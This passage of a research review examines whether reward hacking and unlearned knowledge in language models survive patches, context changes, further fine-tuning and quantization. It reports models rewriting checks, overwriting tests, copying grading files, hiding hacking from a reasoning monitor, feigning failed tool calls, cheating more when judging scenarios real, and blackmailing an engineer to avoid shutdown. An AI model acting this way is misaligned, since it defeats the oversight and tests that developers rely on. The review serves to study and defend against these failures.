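Google compared this run with a similar one in which the part of training that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the model to mention hacking less. It doesn't show that the model deliberately hid anything, because hacks it didn't mention were presumably penalized less often, and reinforcement learning would favor them for that reason alone.

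In one respect, this is worse for a developer than a switch to a different exploit, because the exploit may be the same but one of the best ways to notice it has become less reliable.

### A surviving tendency or a new search

These results show that agents often move to another exploit, but most do not show why. Learning the first exploit may have left the agent with a general tendency to look for exploits, or any agent in the same environment might find the second exploit because it earns reward. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adapting the fair test of relearning. They would train two agents, only one of which had learned the first exploit, in the same patched environment. Both agents would start out equally able to do the task and equally likely to try the second exploit.

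None of these studies makes that comparison. Zarov and colleagues' agents moved from Git to GitHub, but an agent that had never read leaked fixes might have gone to GitHub just as readily. The order of two exploits also does not show that patching the first caused the second. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that deliberately made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. Cursor then began counting them as failures. At one point, the model also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Both exploits avoided a penalty for poor work, but the second might have developed even if Cursor had not patched the first.

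Some evidence shows that a model doesn't need a surviving habit to turn to another exploit. In the number puzzles, the penalty was in place from the first step of reinforcement learning, so training never rewarded the detectable exploit, yet the model still learned to delete the check. It only needed a small initial probability of doing so, which it had because the researchers had first fine-tuned it on examples that included some cheating. Wu and Tang's models also tried to overwrite the tests from the first step, before any reward could have taught them to.

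A test in SocioHack supports the same conclusion. In three rule systems, the researchers reset the trained part of the model every three steps, which discarded what it had learned from earlier exploits. The share of known loopholes it found fell only from 70% to 67%. If redirection depended on habits built up in the weights, the resets should have reduced it considerably. However, the list of patches stayed in the prompt and preserved a record of the earlier exploits, which weakens this evidence.

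The best evidence for a retained tendency also comes from SocioHack. Models trained only on the real regulations found loopholes in the planted systems, which they had never seen. The best of them beat models trained directly on those systems by more than 15 percentage points. Something they had learned clearly carried over. It may have been a tendency to exploit rules, or skill at writing high-scoring plans, which would help in any system that rewards them. Picking the best of several saved versions probably exaggerated the difference.

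If a general tendency to exploit the environment survives the patch, returning to a checkpoint from before the agent learned the first exploit should delay the second. If the agent is only learning whatever increases its reward, it will find the second exploit about as quickly from the earlier checkpoint, and the developers have to change the environment or increase the reward for doing the task as intended.

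Redirection also differs from resurgence, the return of an old response, because the agent learns a new exploit, which takes further training. If an agent deployed with fixed weights returns to the original exploit in a new setting, continued reward cannot explain it, and some of the earlier learning must have survived the patch.

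## Does the behavior return when the context changes?

To test a language model for renewal, researchers would have to train an exploit in, train it out, and then change only the prompt, tools or task, without further training. Few studies include all three steps. Most either train a behavior in without training it out, or test released models whose training history is largely unknown. These studies can show how strongly behavior depends on context, but not whether anything survived removal.

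The closest experiments concern emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, and used another model to judge the answers. All three remedies seemed to work, but the misaligned answers came back when the researchers repeated the questions with cues that resembled the bad training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

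### Good examples mixed with bad ones

The first remedy is to mix ordinary helpful conversations in with the insecure code. The cue in this experiment was a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. It contained instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, but no request for anything harmful.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
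|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked nearly normal without the cue. When the cue was present, GPT-4o misbehaved almost as often after training on 20% insecure code as after training on 90%. Milder cues, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also made misbehavior more common.

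The same effect can appear when the good and bad examples are much more alike than code and conversation. In another experiment the training data consisted entirely of recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions as well as to ones that mentioned fishing.

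From the start, these models were trained on bad answers in contexts involving code or fish and good answers in all others, so a model could learn a separate habit for each. Nobody had trained the behavior out of them. The result still matters for patches because developers rarely repair every environment at once. If 5 environments out of 100 still reward an exploit, the agent may learn to cheat wherever it sees features specific to those 5 and behave well elsewhere.

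### Good training after bad training

The second remedy is closer to a patch because it includes a step meant to remove the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

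These rates are based on very few misaligned answers. Each condition had 2,400 answers (three training runs, eight questions, 100 answers per question), so 0.41% is about ten answers, and the rate without the cue is about one. The misaligned answers were also concentrated in two of the eight questions. There is stronger evidence that a gap exists than for its size, because a gap also appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples, and with good examples from a different source.

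This result fits both of the first two views. On the suppression view, the model passed the standard test while keeping the harmful behavior, and a harmless formatting instruction brought some of it back. On the erasure view, the drop in the cued rate matters most. Models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same cue, so the good examples probably reduced that rate about sixtyfold, even though they were ordinary conversations without the coding prompt. The remaining 0.41% could be there only because training stopped too early.

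The earlier calculation with common and specific weights predicts this kind of partial decline, but an intact memory that the cue only occasionally reactivates would produce the same number of misaligned answers. Counting those answers therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, though a relearning test might.

The experiment also differs from most patches in the context of its good training. The model learned the bad behavior while writing code, received its good training in conversation, and relapsed when given a coding cue (an ABA design). Developers who patch a coding environment keep training the agent on code, so the good examples share most of the original cues.

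*ContextLift* (2026) suggests this should help. In its experiments, mixing general safety examples into harmful fine-tuning data left conditional misalignment in place, because the harmful context still appeared only with harmful answers. Adding good answers in that context broke the link between the context and harmful answers, without using more resources. It did not reduce misalignment outside that context, which was 6.0% after fine-tuning on medical advice, compared with 5.6% for general safety examples. The study used one small model, and according to the paper, such a defense covers only the contexts in its examples. This limit applies to deleting the Git history, because the repaired folders contain no fix for the agent to practice ignoring.

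In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as summarized by Dubiński and colleagues, models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. The safety training did not include agentic tasks, and the tests measured broad misalignment, not whether the models still used the original exploits. Even so, this is the best evidence that a model can seem aligned in one kind of setting while much of its misalignment remains in another.

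Training to remove a behavior can also be too narrow. Anthropic had found that earlier Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model directly on cases like those in the test for this behavior improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

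Here the researchers did try to train a behavior out. The narrow training may never have affected the situations in the audits, so the lack of improvement there doesn't necessarily mean that the old behavior came back. Either way, a developer can't infer much about the agent's behavior in other situations from a good score in the repaired environment. The results also suggest supplementing patching by training the agent on the reasons not to exploit a loophole, as well as on cases where the loophole no longer works.

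Another possible cue is whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 first assessed whether a blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs it judged real and 6.5% of runs it judged to be tests. The paper argues that until developers have ruled out test awareness, they should presume that any improvement in compliance depends on it.

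That presumption is probably too strong. The experimenters did not randomly assign the model's judgments, so whatever made a scenario convincing in a given run may also have made blackmail more likely. The same paper cites a study in which recognizing a test rarely changed a model's behavior, and the changes that did occur went in different directions.

### Tying the behavior to a training prompt

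Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, uses context dependence on purpose. Anthropic describes it as a way to train on flawed data without learning the flaw. In every training prompt, developers include an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior, such as hacking the tests, and they leave it out when they use the model. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is gone. A common explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

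Unlike a patch, inoculation leaves the exploit rewarded throughout training, so its protection depends on keeping the training prompt, and anything the model treats as similar, out of deployment.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how close the resemblance has to be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a data set that included 90 harmless-looking answers matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then fine-tuned ten models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, four of the ten never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than for models trained without it.

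Other prompts also triggered the Hitler answers, including a request to be funny when roleplaying and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Their effect varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny. When training used a second inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century, the answers came back only under that prompt or close paraphrases of it. A developer could not have known in advance which of the two inoculation prompts would be safer.

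Most of these models learned from answers written by other models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, often with written reasoning, and this seems to weaken the effect. In the next experiments, researchers trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. The last column shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions with the training prompt restored.

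| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | another model's | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | another model's, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | another model's, with reasoning | 3.1% |

The reasoning accounts for only part of the last improvement, because the rate had already fallen to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it. A third model, Qwen3-32B, improved little when trained on its own answers. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experiments did, and Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in them by 75 to 90%. But Anthropic did not restore the training prompt in its tests, so the results do not show how much of the misalignment would have returned.

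Inoculation can also require developers to know in advance how the model will cheat. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote an early paper on the method, notes that in supervised fine-tuning it worked best when the prompt described the misbehavior quite specifically, such as by asking for code that works only on the provided test case. But general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which makes the method more useful against exploits that nobody has found yet.

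### Does inoculation work only by changing the prompt?

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that this change alone could reduce the unwanted behavior, whatever the training prompt says. They tried irrelevant training prompts, including one stating that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, and in several of their seven setups these also reduced the unwanted trait at test time. Fixed inoculation prompts often also suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep.

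When Riché and Warncke used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt instead of one fixed version, the wanted traits usually recovered, but in most setups some of the unwanted behavior returned too. Varied wording makes it harder for a model to tie what it learns to a particular phrase. They conclude that dependence on the prompt explains only part of inoculation's success, and that the share differs between setups.

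*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports the view that inoculation prompts do more than confine misalignment to one context. In three models with 6.9 billion weights each, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo prompts. Part of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the prompt had only confined the misalignment to the context it created, restoring the prompt should have removed all of the protection.

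The objection applies to patches too. If an irrelevant sentence about Venus can hide a learned behavior, so can an incidental difference between the environment where an agent learned an exploit and the one where developers test the agent. A low exploit rate in the second environment might then be due to that difference rather than the patch.

Reducing an unwanted behavior does not guarantee that the desired one will replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims about mathematics. Inoculation rarely led them to correct the claim and give the right answer.

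### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

*Countdown-Code* found the gap between prompts with and without instructions for cheating in an inoculation experiment. Inoculation also hurt the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly, which fell early in training and only partly recovered. It recovered more fully when the researchers penalized hacking. The model did best, solving about 78% of the puzzles honestly, when they removed the hacks from the example answers before any training. This prevents the behavior rather than correcting it later, and it requires someone to identify the hacks beforehand.

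Without a special prompt to contain it, the cheating spread beyond the puzzles. *Countdown-Code* tested models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used another model to check the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating.

| Model | Cheating before training | Cheating after training on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

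The form of the exploit changed as well. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function to accept anything, whereas the cheating on HumanEval consisted of writing the expected test answers into the solution. This suggests that training taught the models a general tendency to satisfy the visible check, and that patching the checking function would block only one form of it. The experiment shows how far an exploit can spread but not whether it survives removal, because nobody had trained the cheating out of the models in the table.

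### The same model in a safer or harder environment

A patch can lower the exploit rate before any further training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 released models on tasks such as searching server logs and building data pipelines. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It instead copied the answer from a folder of grading data that the instructions never mentioned. When Thaman removed access to the folder, the same model did the task honestly.

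Across all models and tasks, Thaman's repairs lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. They restricted file access, protected the grading system, verified intermediate steps and randomized intermediate results. The models' success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

The weights were identical in both versions, so if developers see a similar drop in the behavior during training after a patch, they cannot assume that the agent has learned anything. They would have to show that the rate of the behavior kept falling after the patch, or test the agent in an unpatched copy of the environment.

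Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Successful honest solutions now took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including the two that had shown no exploits on the standard tasks.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
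| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own. With no exploits observed on the standard tasks, the true rate there could still be as high as 1.3%, so Claude Opus 4.5 may not have changed. The pattern across all the models is much stronger evidence. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in puzzle games, where most models hacked more as the games became harder.

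Thaman suggests that the models' later training suppresses reward hacking only while honest solutions remain manageable. This resembles resurgence, in which an old response returns when the newer one is no longer rewarded. But Thaman did not observe the models' training and does not know whether any of them once used these exploits and then learned not to. A simpler explanation is that any model is more likely to take a shortcut when the honest route is longer. Either explanation gives developers a reason to test a patched agent on tasks harder than those it trained on.

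### After a successful exploit

For an agent with fixed weights, the nearest equivalent of reinstatement is coming across an exploit that works, whether its own or another agent's.

Roth and colleagues studied the first case with the word-guessing game Wordle. The agent had access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Three models each played 20 runs of ten games and remembered the earlier games in each run. Often a model played several games before it first opened the answer file. After that, it almost always cheated again, and Roth and colleagues describe hacking as "addictive".

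The model may simply have cheated again because it now knew where to find the answer, and reusing the file took almost no exploration. The comparison also mixes different runs, and a run in which the model cheated once may have been more prone to cheating from the start. Two other models did not cheat at all in this setup. No one had trained the models in the experiment to stop using the file, so the model that cheated repeatedly was continuing to use a newly discovered exploit rather than returning to an old one.

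Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the second case with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. Their instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required them to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, it cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

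Seeing the cheat caused only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 agents working by themselves cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. In a later experiment that kept the sentence, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. Rates for other models also changed sharply, and GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

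Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had been accepted, but some also cheated after seeing rejected ones. They copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and 68% of the time when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Even a rejected cheat contained code that could pass the faulty test.

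In one variation, Vaid presented the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. A patched agent that finds one of its old successful exploits in a saved log or a shared repository might copy it too.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Among agents that moved on to one with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline. The weights never changed, so the tendency evidently depended mostly on the conversation. It did not always last, since after cheating had spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules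 on the next.

When the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The warning was a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record did mark the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. Reminders of extinction similarly reduce relapse in animals, although the message here also gave agents information they could use directly.

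Vaid did not train cheating out of any model before the tests. The models' developers may have done so before release, in which case the results would be an example of reinstatement. But a model that had never cheated in training could also copy working code that its team had apparently approved. Distinguishing these explanations would again require comparing two versions of a model that cheat equally rarely when alone, where only one version had learned the exploit and then had it trained out.

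## Does unlearned knowledge return with further training?

Changing the context doesn't change a model's weights. Researchers can also look for surviving learning by training the model again and seeing how quickly the old material comes back. Most experiments of this kind concern facts, because researchers can choose facts that a model could have learned only from particular documents, try to make the model forget them, and check whether it did.

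### How unlearning works

An unlearning experiment starts with a forget set, which is the material to remove, and usually a retain set, which is material the model should keep. Language models learn by lowering their loss, which is high when they give the correct next word a low probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the general objective as:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

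The constant λ sets the weight of the retained material, and some methods drop the second term. The methods differ most in their forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so every step makes that text less probable. It has no built-in stopping point and can continue until the model no longer writes sensibly about anything.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows gradient ascent as the text being unlearned becomes less likely. It multiplies each step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. This factor starts at 1 and, with β at the common setting of 0.1, falls to 0.18 by the time a passage is ten billion times less likely. Small drops across many words can produce a decrease this large, because a passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

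RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations in one of the model's layers toward a random direction when the model reads forget text, and keeps them close to their original values when it reads other text. Refusal training is a simpler method that teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. This mainly adds a new answer and does less to weaken the old one.

### The relearning test and its control

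In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and then question it about the forgotten material. If the fine-tuning data contain the answers, any model could learn them, so researchers learn more by fine-tuning on only part of the forget set and asking about the rest, or by using other data. Researchers call recovery after training on harmless data "benign relearning".

Studies from 2024 made further training a standard test of unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, but it reproduced the passage after they fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of business questions and found that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning.

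Łucki and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the model's accuracy on a four-option test fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 62.4%.

As with exploits, such a result is hard to interpret without a control that never had the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues included such a control in their experiment on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They tried to make a version of Llama-2-7B forget 10 of the authors, and their control was a model that had learned only about the other 190. They fine-tuned the control on the same harmless data as the unlearned models, for up to 47 steps, and it never produced any of the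 missing names.

A fair test also requires an equal starting point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares unlearning methods at nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten questions. The model unlearned with one method still relearned less than the model unlearned with the other, a difference that their accuracy before relearning did not show.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap to the control but not closed it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned models directly on forgotten TOFU answers. The paper's own method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, but not as well as the control, a model retrained without those answers. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its new method also weakens under relearning.

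### Sentence structure matters more than topic

Unlearned knowledge can return even when a model is trained further on unrelated text. An earlier benchmark had found that more relevant data restored more knowledge, but Yoon and colleagues point out that its more relevant data sets were also larger, so the models trained on them for more steps. When they gave every data set the same number of steps, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, training on 20 paragraphs of the dummy text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much knowledge as training on passages about Harry Potter.

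They then compared topic and sentence structure directly. The forgotten questions all asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. To score the similarity of two sentences, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

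In one comparison, models fine-tuned on the same authors recovered none of the names, while models fine-tuned on different authors recovered 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. There were only ten forgotten authors, so each name changes the recovery rate by about ten percentage points, but the same pattern appeared with three unlearning methods and in a second, smaller model.

The names probably return because unlearning mostly suppressed the wording around them, which fine-tuning on similar sentences restores. Every answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", and this shared wording lost more probability than the names did. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the names correctly without any further training.

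Rewriting the forget questions in many ways before unlearning removed most of this weakness. When given the opening words, the model then produced 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later steps. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on similar sentences no longer brought any names back.

If exploits behave the same way, the riskiest later training for a patched agent would be legitimate tasks that resemble the exploit in form, such as those that require reading a project's Git history. None of these experiments tested that.

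### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Xu and colleagues looked for forgetting that relearning does not undo. They tried to remove knowledge of scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights. After a single removal request, accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell from 78.9% to between 60.3% and 77.7% across six methods, and relearning brought it back to at least 75.5%.

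A series of 100 requests did far more damage. The table shows the results for gradient ascent. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8%, then 80.8% | 14.4%, then 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1%, then 80.0% | 6.2%, then 65.0% |
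| 0.00003 | 0.0%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed ruined but recovered completely. Xu and colleagues compared its internal activity before and after and found that in reversible cases like these, the activity kept most of its structure. At the highest learning rate, the model permanently lost both the knowledge it was meant to forget and everything else. This run therefore did not meet Xu and colleagues' definition of successful erasure, which requires irreversible damage confined to the forget set.

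In the first two rows, accuracy on the forget set ended slightly above its original level, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost. Without a control, the two effects are hard to separate.

An unlearning method can also look good because it damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning of hazardous knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of it regained 30. Some versions regained little because their general behavior had collapsed, and others because unlearning had hardly changed them.

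### Neurons that mask an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined neurons in unlearned models to distinguish erasing a fact from hiding it. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by the effect of a small increase in that activity on the answer's probability. Neurons with a positive influence support the answer, and those with a negative influence oppose it. Erasing a fact should weaken the support, but in most of the models they examined, the opposition grew by more than the support shrank.

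A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues measured whether each layer of the model favored the right answer or a random alternative. A model without the relevant knowledge would favor the right answer half the time. After unlearning with a common method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, some later layers favored it only about 20% of the time. A model can't score that far below chance unless something in it still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

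Yang and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, would relearn facts about celebrities that it had unlearned. They fine-tuned it on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 ordinary instructions. In the first case, they tested it on the remaining facts. Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes the creation of opposing neurons during unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after training on a tenth of the facts | Accuracy after training on ordinary instructions |
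|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Every model started at 0% because the researchers kept only the three-option questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. A model with no knowledge left would score about 33% if fine-tuning only made it guess again at random. The first three figures in the middle column are well above that, but none in the last column are, so this experiment is not good evidence that ordinary instructions bring facts back.

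On TOFU, the model wrote out its answers, so the results do not depend on guessing among options. Yang and colleagues scored each answer by how much of the correct answer it contained. After unlearning with RMU, fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set (about four answers) raised the score on the rest from 14 to 88, close to the original model's 90. After unlearning with SSIUU, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 18 to 32.

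The opposing neurons fit the suppression view well and resemble the inhibition that psychologists infer in rats. But influence scores estimate only the effect of small changes, so they don't show by themselves that switching these neurons off would bring the answers back.

### Recovery through compression

Forgotten text can return without any new training. Developers often quantize a model before releasing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization alone can bring back much of what a model had apparently forgotten. Unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding often gives the original and the unlearned model the same values.

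*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the test with a control. It measured how closely models reproduced passages from books they were supposed to forget. After four-bit quantization, the score of a model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, rose from 0 to 71.3. The score of the control, a model retrained without the books, fell by less than half a point, to 14.0. Because quantization did not raise the control's score, the text must still have been recoverable from the unlearned model's weights.

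Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the effect to a numerical fault in popular unlearning software. The software stores weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than 0.00006. A typical unlearning step is about 0.00001, so it doesn't change a weight of 0.02 no matter how often training repeats it. The same step can change a weight of 0.001, where the gaps are much smaller.

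With the two most widely used sets of unlearning code, 83% to 95% of the model's weights never changed. The forgetting depended on changes to weights close to zero, and some four-bit formats round most of those changes away. Yuan and Yuan switched to stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve small changes on average. Llama-2-7B's score for reproducing news text it had been trained to forget, measured after quantization, then fell from 30.2 to 0.09.

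Part of that improvement came from stronger unlearning, because the weights moved further. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training earlier to avoid excessive forgetting, quantization still raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 with stochastic rounding. *KUDA* (2026), which changes internal representations, also reports forgetting that largely survives four-bit quantization. Developers can therefore often fix recovery through compression, and such recovery does not show that neural networks in general keep what they have learned. Developers who compress a patched agent before deployment would still be wise to test the compressed version.

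### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many relearning tests cannot support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their main objection is that fine-tuning can teach the model the knowledge anew, which researchers then mistake for knowledge that survived unlearning.

They demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so its training data cannot have included TOFU's invented authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning one invented author's birthplace should not help with another's, yet accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick some of the right answers. A model that has undergone unlearning could improve in the same way without recovering any of the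 removed knowledge.

The result also depends on how researchers score the model's answers. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, such as C, or to the text of the answers. When Feng and colleagues scored letters, fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to roughly their original accuracy on hazardous biology. When they scored the text, fine-tuning often did not restore that accuracy, especially in models unlearned with NPO. Fine-tuning may have restored the models' ability to answer with letters more than their knowledge of biology. Models also tended to relearn from fewer examples when the examples were in the format used for unlearning, so a test in a different format could miss knowledge the model still has.

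Their objection also applies to prompts optimized to draw out forgotten knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to reach about 55% accuracy on roughly 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits (1,300 × 0.55 answers, at 2 bits each). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token provides about 15 bits, so the prompt itself could hold about 1,500 bits, enough to encode those answers. Feng and colleagues also optimized a prompt on a model that had memorized the test, and the same prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

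This shows that a prompt can itself supply answers, but not that Łucki and colleagues' prompt did, since they optimized it on fewer than ten questions. The objection to fine-tuning is also weaker for experiments that used few examples, because five offer much less opportunity to teach a pattern than 100. Yoon and colleagues' test is the hardest to dismiss, because it required exact names and the control never produced one.

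### Fast relearning with nothing left to remember

Even a perfect control would not settle everything, because a model that retains no information about some data can still learn them quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this with a one-weight model in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, contrary to what researchers often assume.

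The input x is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the same number. The model multiplies the input by its weight a and has never trained on this task, so a is 0. Its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is half the squared error, and because x² is always 1, it equals ½(a − 1)² for every example. The gradient of this loss is a − 1, or −1 at the start. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives:

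new a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

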